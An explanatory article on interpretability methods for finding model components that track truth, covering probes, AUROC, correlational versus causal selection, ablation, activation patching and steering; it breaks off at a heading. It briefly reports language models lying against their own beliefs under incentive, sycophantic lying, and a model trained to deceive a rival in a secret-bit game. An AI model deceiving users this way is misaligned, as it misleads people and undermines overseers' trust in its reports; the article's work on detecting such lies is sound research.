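# Correlational and Causal Evidence in Choosing Model Components for Truth Detection

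## What does it mean for a component to track correct answers?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anyone who has the model's weights can record the numbers it computes along the way. Since about 2022, researchers have used these numbers to look for parts of the network whose values differ between true and false text, or between right and wrong answers. They hope to use such parts to detect a model's errors and lies, and to reduce them. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations.

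Components whose values differ between true and false text are fairly easy to find but harder to interpret, because they may have no effect on whether the model's own output is true.

### The parts of a model

Almost all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector twice, once from its attention heads and once from a block of neurons called an MLP. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

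$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention heads have made their addition. Unrolled over all the layers, the last vector equals the input embedding plus everything that any head or MLP added along the way. That is why it makes sense to single out one head and ask about its contribution.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of information from them to the stream. LLaMA-7B, a model used in much of the early work on truth, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. A neuron works at a single position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes it as a pair of weight vectors. The neuron multiplies the stream by the first vector and applies a nonlinear function to get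 a single number, then adds the second vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get around this. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

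Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$. The first term penalises errors in the copy $\hat{x}$, and the second pushes most entries of $a$ to zero. Each row of $W_{dec}$ is a sparse feature, and the matching entry of $a$ measures how strongly that feature is active. According to Zhang and colleagues, there are typically 16 to 128 times as many features as there are numbers in the model's own vector. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose residual stream has 8,192 numbers, that means between about 131,000 and just over a million features.

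A direction is a unit vector $v$ in activation space, and the dot product $v \cdot x$ measures an activation $x$ along it. Sparse features are directions, and researchers can also fit a direction directly to labelled examples. Here, "component" means a head, neuron, sparse feature or direction. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

### Probes and their scores

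A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard linear kind, $p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$, where $x$ is one head's output at the last token of a question and its answer. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, adjusts $\theta$ until the predicted probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. The fitted $\theta$, scaled to length one, is a direction.

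A cruder method, which needs no optimisation, is to subtract the average activation on false examples from the average on true ones, giving $\theta_{mm} = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. This is called the difference of means, or mass-mean direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that it can disagree with logistic regression even on clean data. Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates. Truth adds (1, 0) and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while the topic, which is unrelated to truth, adds either (3, 3) or (−3, −3). The true examples then lie at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and the false ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which truth changes the activation. Logistic regression instead finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the two classes perfectly because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the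 topic. The better classifier therefore uses a different direction from the one in which truth changes the activation. This matters little for reading the label, but may matter a great deal for intervening on the activations.

The same four points show the difference between the two usual scores. Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly at a given cut-off, preferably measured on examples held out from fitting. Along (1, 0) the true examples score 4 and −2 and the false ones 2 and −4, so a cut-off at zero gets half of them right. AUROC needs no cut-off, because it is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here the true example scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

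AUROC is also harder to inflate than accuracy when the classes are unequal. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, a detector that always outputs "correct" has 80 per cent accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

### Three labels that share the name of truth

A probe needs a label, and the literature uses at least three under much the same name.

One thing a component can track is the truth of a statement. Marks and Tegmark consider only declarative factual sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", which is false regardless of who wrote it or how any model judges it. They explicitly exclude question answering because, under their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value.

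A component can also track whether the model's own answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", compared each generated answer with the reference ("Hartford"), and labeled it 1 if correct and 0 if not. These labels depend on the model as well as the question, so a different model yields a different dataset. For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, probing the tokens that held the exact answer gave an AUROC of 0.85, but probing the end of the question, before the model had generated anything, already gave 0.76. Orgad and colleagues interpret this early signal as reflecting the model's general ability to answer the question. A component that carries the signal predicts correctness without tracking whether a particular answer is true.

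Honesty is different again, and means that the model's output agrees with what the model has represented as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ground truth, the model's belief and its statement. Accuracy compares the belief with the ground truth, and honesty compares the statement with the belief. Suppose a model gives the US poverty rate in 2020 as 11.4 per cent in answer to a neutral question, then puts a much lower figure in a press release under a prompt that rewards good news. Its belief is accurate but its statement is dishonest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

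A model's "belief" can be defined as a pattern of consistent answers to neutral questions, without reference to activations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) seems right to call honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

The Connecticut question shows how correctness and honesty can vary independently:

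| Model has represented as true | Model outputs | Answer correct? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | Hartford | yes | yes |
| Hartford | New Haven | no | no |
| New Haven | New Haven | no | yes |
| New Haven | Hartford | yes | no |

Definitions differ over the last row. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts an answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one, so every lie is an untruth. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and the model intends someone to accept it, even if the statement is true. A yes-or-no label also cannot represent statements on which a model has no knowledge either way, so *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the value "neither" for them.

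The distinction between these labels matters only when they differ. In many datasets they rarely do, so a component that separates one label separates the others too. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which they differ. The prompt contains a secret bit, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are identical, so a probe fitted only on these trials could have been measuring either. On rival trials, with a model that had learned to deceive every time, that probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006 at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it does show that the true bit could still be read from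 the activations.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides a less artificial case. Its probes for the truth of statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its earlier answer for the one the user prefers.

### Choosing 16 heads out of 1,000

Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, and a researcher has 1,000 statements, half of them true. The researcher runs the model once on each statement and records every head's output at the last token. For each head, the researcher trains one probe on 800 of the statements and measures its accuracy on the 200 held-out statements, then keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. This is correlational selection because it chooses heads by how well their activations predict the label.

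Li and colleagues ranked heads in essentially this way. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They turned the questions into 5,918 question-answer pairs and split the pairs 4 to 1. Many heads in LLaMA-7B did no better than chance, while the best one, the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3 per cent accuracy.

Part of any such ranking is luck. On 200 balanced examples, a useless probe scores 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of 1,000 useless and independent probes would therefore score about 61 per cent, and the sixteenth best nearly 58. So 16 heads could score well above 50 per cent even in a model where no head has anything to do with truth. Researchers can check for this by scoring the chosen heads again on fresh examples, or by repeating the whole procedure with random labels, a baseline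 that Barez and colleagues recommend and call control tasks. A result like 83.3 per cent on more than a thousand held-out pairs is far above what luck could produce.

Suppose the results for the 16 heads replicate on new statements. The researcher has then shown that the label is decodable from each head, meaning that a linear function of the head's output predicts the label better than chance, for statements like these and at this token position.

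The selected heads may be responding to a confound, such as topic or familiar wording, that goes along with truth in these statements but not in others. All sixteen may also hold the same information. When Li and colleagues trained a single probe on the outputs of all heads together, it reached 84.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.3 per cent for the best single head, so the other thousand or so heads added almost nothing. The ranking also doesn't rule out the heads it omitted. A head at 50 per cent might encode the label in a nonlinear form, or do earlier processing that the true answer depends on, and Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" as a conclusion that low probe accuracy cannot support.

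The largest gap is between carrying information and using it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets. High probe accuracy shows that a head meets the first condition, but not whether the model uses the information the head carries.

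### Reading a component and changing it

People want to use these heads for two purposes. The first is detection, in which the model runs as usual and a detector computes $\theta \cdot x$ from the chosen activations, then flags the output if the score indicates a wrong answer. The model's text does not change. Detection only requires that the score keep predicting the label on the inputs where the detector runs.

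The other job is control, which means changing the activation to change the output, for instance by replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$ for some direction $v$ and strength $\alpha$. Li and colleagues intended this from the start. On TruthfulQA they measured a 40 per cent gap between the accuracy of probes on LLaMA-7B's activations and the accuracy of the answers it generated, and they proposed to close it by shifting the activations of the best-ranked heads in the "truthful" direction. However well those activations predict correctness, this works only if the later layers respond to what the heads add to the residual stream.

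A researcher who cares about control could rank components by their effects in the first place. Zhang and colleagues write the effect of a component $o$ on some output $F$, such as the probability of the right answer, as

$$\Delta F(o) = F(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

This is the change in $F$ when the researcher sets the activation to another value $\tilde{o}$ by ablation (removing the component's contribution), activation patching (copying in a value from a run on another input) or steering (adding a multiple of a direction). Choosing components by the size of $\Delta F$ is causal selection. It takes more compute because each component needs its own run on each statement. Ranking 1,000 heads on 200 statements takes 200,000 modified runs, whereas the probes in the toy example needed 1,000 ordinary ones. This partly explains why so many studies select by correlation and test for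 causes afterwards or not at all.

A component chosen because it predicts truth may not help cause truthful output. The 16 heads do help if disabling them produces more false answers than disabling 16 random heads does, or if shifting them produces more true answers.

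## Why can a component predict truth without the model using it?

Researchers studying grammar in language models encountered this problem before anyone probed for truth. They trained probes to predict features such as parts of speech from a model's activations, and took high accuracy as a sign that the model represents grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that an expressive enough probe can learn the task by itself. To check for this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags, which they called a control task. Random tags correspond to nothing in the model, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. On the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per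 cent on random tags. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

However, a probe can pass a control task even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses information by removing it. They trained a linear probe on the activations of BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, and projected out the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on the remaining activations until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

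A probe could decode fine-grained parts of speech with 89.5 per cent accuracy, and removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5 per cent. The starts of phrases were nearly as easy to decode (85.1 per cent, against 59.3 for guessing), yet removing them left word prediction at 94.2 per cent, slightly above the original 94.0. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that this removal method did less damage than removing random directions in two of three cases, and recommends more precise methods. But the method is imprecise because it removes too much, which can't explain why removing the starts of phrases did no harm.

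### A common cause

This can happen when something earlier in the network drives both the component and the output. Suppose an early layer computes whether a person's name was common in the training data, and head A, in a later layer, is active when it was. Other components, on a separate path, recall facts about the person and do so more accurately for common names. Say half the questions concern common names, and the model answers 90 per cent of those correctly but only 30 per cent of the rest. A probe that outputs "correct" when head A is active and "incorrect" otherwise is then right 80 per cent of the time. Ablating head A changes no answers, because the recall path doesn't run through it.

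Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general argument with refusal instead of truth. If an activation $h$ predicts whether the model refuses ($y$), then $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. This correlation doesn't determine $p(y \mid do(h))$, the effect of setting $h$ by hand, because an earlier concept may influence both $h$ and the refusal. More data of the same kind would not help, since the correlations could be the same whether $h$ affects refusal or only shares a cause with it.

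Question difficulty could easily be such a common cause for correct answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether that model answers correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66 per cent of the time, but always guessing the majority class would have scored 62.9 per cent. Removing the directions the probes relied on flipped between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of predictions, depending on the protocol. This small effect is only weak evidence that correctness information has almost no causal role, because the probes had found very little of that information.

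### Spare copies

The model may also hold the same information in several places and use only some of them. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, give a minimal example. Suppose an activation consists of two identical copies of a vector, $z = [s, s]$, and the later layers read only the first. A probe can get the same accuracy from either copy and may end up with all its weight on the second. Changing $z$ along the probe's direction then alters only the second copy, so the output stays the same. The model doesn't use the probe's direction, but it still uses $s$ through the first copy.

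Tucker and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in BERT. They split its 768-number activations in half and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a unit of information), but together they carried only 2.7, so nearly everything in one half was also in the other. They then trained probes with a random part of the input blanked out at each step, so that each probe had to rely on all the copies. Interventions based on these probes showed that some models used grammar, even where interventions based on ordinary probes had found no effect.

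Information about truth may well be redundant in the same way, since a probe on all the heads together barely beat the best single head in Li and colleagues' experiment. A high-ranking head could then hold a copy that no later component uses. It could also hold one of several copies that the model does use, in which case ablating it may have little effect because others compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such compensation after the ablation of whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it after ablating single heads in several model families, though it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

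### Information left in the stream

According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), information that a layer adds to the residual stream persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". The paper reports hints that some heads and neurons delete information, but a model can work well with unused information left in its stream.

Networks also retain information that was never useful for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, about the same as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the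 pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent.

A language model's architecture prevents some of the information in its activations from affecting later tokens. The next token depends on the final vector at the current position, and after the last attention layer, information can no longer move there from earlier positions. A probe might decode truth perfectly from the last layer's output at an earlier token, even though that output cannot affect any token the model has yet to generate.

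In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, a probe may have been reading a leftover or spare copy of the bit. The model had learned to reverse the bit for a rival every time, so it must have used the bit somewhere, and a probe could still read it perfectly at the final layer. Yet pushing activations along such a probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the push was larger than the typical length of the residual stream vector. The test was crude because it applied the same push on every trial, whatever the bit was.

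A probe can also read information many layers before the model uses it. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues and probed for how expert the other speaker was. Accuracy peaked at 79 per cent at layer 8 of 80, with chance at 25. They then took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one speaker's expertise and added the difference in activations at a chosen layer. On a scale where 1 means that the difference carries through fully to a probe on the last layer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. Part of that rise is expected because a later change passes through fewer layers that could weaken it. But the late changes also altered about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while those at layer 8 altered almost none.

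A model can also use a component in some cases but not others. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave a language model sequences of symbols from a random process with hidden states. Information about which symbols tend to follow which was easy to decode throughout. Patching that information steered the output when the latest symbol was the best guide to the next one, but had essentially no effect when the hidden state was the best guide.

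### Probes that point along quiet directions

The method of fitting a probe can also favour directions that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives why for regression probes, which predict a number. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. With $\lambda = 0$, it is ordinary least squares.

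Describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Let $z_j$ be example $j$'s coordinate along one of them and $f_j$ the target, both shifted to average zero. Since the coordinates are uncorrelated, the problem splits into a separate one for each direction, with a single weight $w$ to choose:

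$$\mathcal{L}_v(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}(w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing through by $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\mathrm{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the coordinate's covariance with the target and the variance is the coordinate's own.

Without the penalty, a direction's weight is the covariance between its coordinate and the target, divided by the coordinate's variance. Even if the direction is unrelated to the target, the covariance in a sample of size $n$ is typically about $\sigma_v \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Dividing by the variance $\sigma_v^2$ gives a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ approaches zero.

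Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the target has standard deviation 1, and each direction's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction that the model uses has variance 4 and covariance 1, so its weight is 0.25. An unused direction has variance 0.0001 (standard deviation 0.01) and a typical chance covariance of 0.01 × 1 / 100 = 0.0001, so its weight is 1, four times as large. Adding $\lambda/n = 0.1$ to each variance changes the weights to 1/4.1 (about 0.244) and 0.0001/0.1001 (about 0.001).

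The inflated weight does little harm to prediction, because the unused coordinate hardly varies. But it turns the probe's direction 76 degrees away from the one the model uses, so an intervention along the probe's direction would mostly change a coordinate the model ignores. With a thousand such coordinates, the angle would typically exceed 89 degrees. The ridge penalty would reduce the angle to about 7 degrees.

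As $\lambda$ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone. For a true/false label, that limit is the difference-of-means direction.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with prompts about the birth years of 8,000 people, each ending "was born in 19". They fitted directions to the residual stream at layer 8. To test a direction, they ran a prompt about one person, for example someone born in the 1920s, and replaced the activation's coordinate along that direction with the coordinate from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. Intervention loss is the squared error between the decade the model then predicted and the second person's birth decade. For comparison, they trained a third direction to minimise intervention loss directly.

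| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on intervention outcomes | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The best decoder had an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Some of its decoding success was overfitting. With a fifth of the data held out, its decoding loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while ridge's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28, so an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the problem. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, the unpenalised probe decoded about ten times better than ridge even on held-out data, and interventions along it still had virtually no effect.

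The target here is a birth year rather than truth, and the derivation covers regression on continuous targets, whereas most truth probes are logistic. The derivation shows that an unpenalised probe is liable to point the wrong way, but not that a regularised probe is faithful. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by running interventions, and the resulting ridge direction removed only about half of the intervention loss.

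In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct between the features that align with a truth probe and those that affect the model's answers. They ranked the sparse features of one layer by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ablating features on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features only on the probe list flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent.

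This comparison overstates the advantage of the shared features, since the second ranking is already an estimate of causal effect, and on held-out statements the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. In a more informative comparison, ablating 16 features chosen by both alignment and activation flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, against 6.1 per cent when features were chosen by alignment alone. A feature can have a large weight in the probe but rarely be active, like the quiet direction in the worked example.

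Many decodable directions do control the output. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), Srivastav looked for the principal component of Qwen 3.5-2B that best separates English from Chinese, considering only the 150 with the highest variance. Adding that component at layer 18 while the model answered English prompts made 99.4 per cent of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for random directions of the same size.

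### Why an L1 penalty picks one component out of many

An L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$, sets most weights to exactly zero, so researchers also use it to select components, such as a few neurons that predict hallucinated answers. The selection is unreliable when several components carry the same signal. Suppose two neurons are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The ridge penalty is proportional to $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$ if one neuron has all the weight and to $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ if they share it equally, so ridge keeps both. The L1 penalty is the same either way. With real neurons, which are never quite identical, chance variation in the sample determines which one gets the weight, and the other then adds almost nothing to the prediction.

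Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Their setting has two equally good noisy measurements of an important hidden variable, plus a weaker predictor. As the sample grows, the lasso becomes equally likely to pick either measurement first, and it then picks the weaker predictor before the other measurement. With $q$ such measurements, it picks each one first about $1/q$ of the time. So if the model uses one neuron in a cluster of ten near-copies, an L1 probe that keeps only one of them will give the neuron the model uses a weight of zero about nine times in ten, which is why a zero weight isn't evidence that a neuron is irrelevant.

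Repeating the selection on many random halves of the data and keeping the predictors that are picked often can make the problem worse. In a simulation with ten measurements of the hidden variable, each correlated with it at 0.9, the selections were divided among the ten, so each ranked below many weaker predictors. Faletto and Bien suggest counting how often the lasso picks any member of a cluster of correlated predictors.

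### Components that matter but are hard to read

Selecting components by probe accuracy can also fail by leaving out ones that the model relies on. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both failures in a vision transformer they trained to count up to ten black shapes in an image. The model has a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector, called CLS, from which it computes its answer.

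One experiment used an image with two objects and a copy with one object removed. Copying the remaining object's middle-layer activation from the first image into the second changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, although that object sat in the same place in both images. The activation evidently carried information about the total, yet linear probes on object patches recovered the count poorly at those layers. In the final layers, the same kind of probe exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the predicted count. Probes on the CLS vector passed 90 per cent by the middle layers, but the vector affected the answer only in the last layers.

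Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still gathering the count from the object patches in the middle layers and has finished by the later ones. The readable count in the final patches would then be another leftover that the model no longer uses. The probes may have scored poorly partly because each probe was given one patch at a time, and the count may be spread over several. In an image with four objects, copying three of the patches never restored the full count.

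*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for text and images. One direction at layer 8 affected the output far more than any of 100 random directions of equal length. It separated navigation problems from Boolean logic problems with only 54 per cent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 per cent. The direction may well represent something other than the type of problem, but anyone who ranked directions by how well they separate the two types would have discarded it.

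## What do ablation, activation patching and steering each establish?

Ablation, activation patching and steering all test whether changing a component changes the output. But each establishes something different, and a component can pass one test and fail another.

### Removing a component

Let $h$ be a component's activation on some input, such as the output of one attention head. Zero ablation sets $h \leftarrow 0$, and mean ablation sets $h \leftarrow \bar{h}$, the component's average activation over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a head adds nearly the same large vector on every input, later layers may depend on that vector, and zeroing the head could break the model for reasons unrelated to truth. Mean ablation keeps the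 constant part of the head's output and removes only the variation between inputs.

To remove a direction $d$ of length one, researchers project it out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

For example, projecting $d = (1, 0)$ out of $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. The part of $h$ perpendicular to $d$ doesn't change. The coordinate along $d$ becomes zero rather than its average value, so this is a kind of zero ablation.

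Ablation tests whether a model needs a component. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and 60 per cent after a researcher ablates 16 heads. The model needed those heads for some of its correct answers. If accuracy instead stays at 80 per cent, the model can do without them, at least while its other components are intact.

### Patching in both directions

Ablation removes everything that varies in a component, whereas activation patching changes only what differs between two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with an activation copied from "The Louvre is in". The two prompts have the same language and sentence structure, so patching identifies components that process the landmark. For truth, a suitable pair might be "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", each followed by a request to answer "True" or "False".

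The first input is the clean one and the second is the corrupted one. A restoring patch, or denoising, copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. It tests whether the clean value is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. A corrupting patch, or noising, copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. It tests whether the clean value is necessary for that behaviour.

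Activation patching can give different results depending on whether it restores clean values in a corrupted run or corrupts values in a clean run. Suppose the model gives the right answer only when components A and B both have their clean values. Corrupting either one then breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If a clean value in either component is enough, restoring one recovers the behaviour and corrupting only one does nothing. Two heads that hold copies of the same information behave in this second way, so corrupting one of them may have no effect even though the model uses both.

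To measure the size of an effect, let $z$ be the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it computes probabilities. The total effect is the difference in $z$ between the clean and corrupted runs. The indirect effect of a component is the change in $z$ when a researcher restores only that component. Dividing the second by the first gives the normalised indirect effect:

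$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{z_{\mathrm{patched}} - z_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{z_{\mathrm{clean}} - z_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $z$ is 3 on the clean statement and −2 on the corrupted one, so the total effect is 5. Restoring head A raises $z$ from −2 to −1, so the indirect effect is 1 and the NIE is 0.2. The model still answers "False", so a researcher who counted only flipped answers would record no effect. Now suppose that corrupting head A in the clean run lowers $z$ from 3 to 2.8. This drop is only 4 per cent of the total effect, whereas restoring the head recovered 20 per cent. One would expect such a small drop if other heads carry the same signal.

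The NIE can exceed 1. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched the residual stream of Pythia-410m at two words of a movie review and recovered about 120 per cent of the total effect. The patched run, which mixed two inputs, moved the output further than either input did alone.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful patch identifies components that are sufficient to change a behaviour, but that researchers often describe those components as the mechanism. Other sets of components might work just as well, and the model might normally rely on one of those. They also set a stricter standard for necessity than Heimersheim and Nanda do, requiring researchers who claim that an answer would have been different without certain heads to specify what else stays fixed. They still recommend patching in both directions as a practical step. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50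 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Steering with a direction $d$ at strength $\alpha$ needs no second input. If truthful answers become more common as $\alpha$ grows, then adding $d$ is sufficient to produce more of them at the strengths and on the prompts tested. The model may still not use $d$ when it isn't being steered. Joshi and colleagues point out that a steering vector may combine several concepts, or work by a route the model doesn't normally take.

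Steering by subtracting a fixed multiple of $d$ also differs from projecting $d$ out. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, even those with no component along $d$, whereas projection removes only the component each activation has.

| Intervention | Change | An effect is evidence that | Without an effect, it is still possible that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | $h \leftarrow 0$ or $h \leftarrow \bar{h}$ | the model needs the component | other components compensate |
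| Projection | $h - (h \cdot d)d$ | the model needs something along $d$ | the same information lies in other directions |
| Corrupting patch | corrupted value into clean run | the model needs the clean value | a spare copy is enough |
| Restoring patch | clean value into corrupted run | the clean value is enough to restore the behaviour | the behaviour needs several components at once |
| Steering | $h + \alpha d$ | adding $d$ at this strength is enough | the strength or the layer was wrong |

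### Controls that make a result readable

An effect is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary change of the same size would have done. Researchers therefore usually compare it with the effect of changing the same number of random components from the same layers by the same amount. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) makes this comparison in a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Removing 100 directions found by probes reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 93 per cent, but removing 100 random directions reduced it by 59 per cent, because the layer had only 128 dimensions. The difference was much clearer with 32 directions, where removing probe directions reduced it by 83 per cent and removing random ones by 4 per cent.

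A random control should change the activations by about as much as the intervention it is compared with. Removing a random direction changes very little if the activations hardly vary along it, so Jiang also tested random directions along which they varied about as much as along the probe's direction. For steering, the random vector should be as long as the steering vector. If a researcher has optimised an edit at the chosen heads, the edit at random heads should be optimised too, because optimised edits can also work there.

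The second control is a dose curve, which shows the effect at several values of $\alpha$. An effect that grows steadily with $\alpha$ and reverses when $\alpha$ changes sign is more convincing than an effect at one large value.

The researcher also has to check that the output stays coherent. A badly damaged model may give fewer false answers only because it gives fewer answers. Heimersheim and Nanda note that logit differences are vulnerable to a similar error. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any damage that flattens the output lowers that probability and looks like partial recovery. Examining the two logits separately reveals the problem. Coherence scores also need checking. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose the layers to steer by their NIE and used a single language model to score coherence,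 without measuring its agreement with human raters.

Finally, a null result means little without a positive control, an intervention that ought to work. Jiang found that standard code for Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, returns the residual stream from one block too early without giving an error message. In the middle of the network, this vector differed from the right one by 31 per cent of its length. Tanyel and Ayvaz provide an exact positive control. They prove that, with two inputs of equal length, replacing the whole residual stream at every position of one layer must give an NIE of exactly 1, so any other value points to a bug.

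Even with these controls, an effect may hold only for the prompts used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends repeating a patch on held-out families of prompts and patching in unrelated states, which should have no effect.

### Changing enough, and changing nothing else

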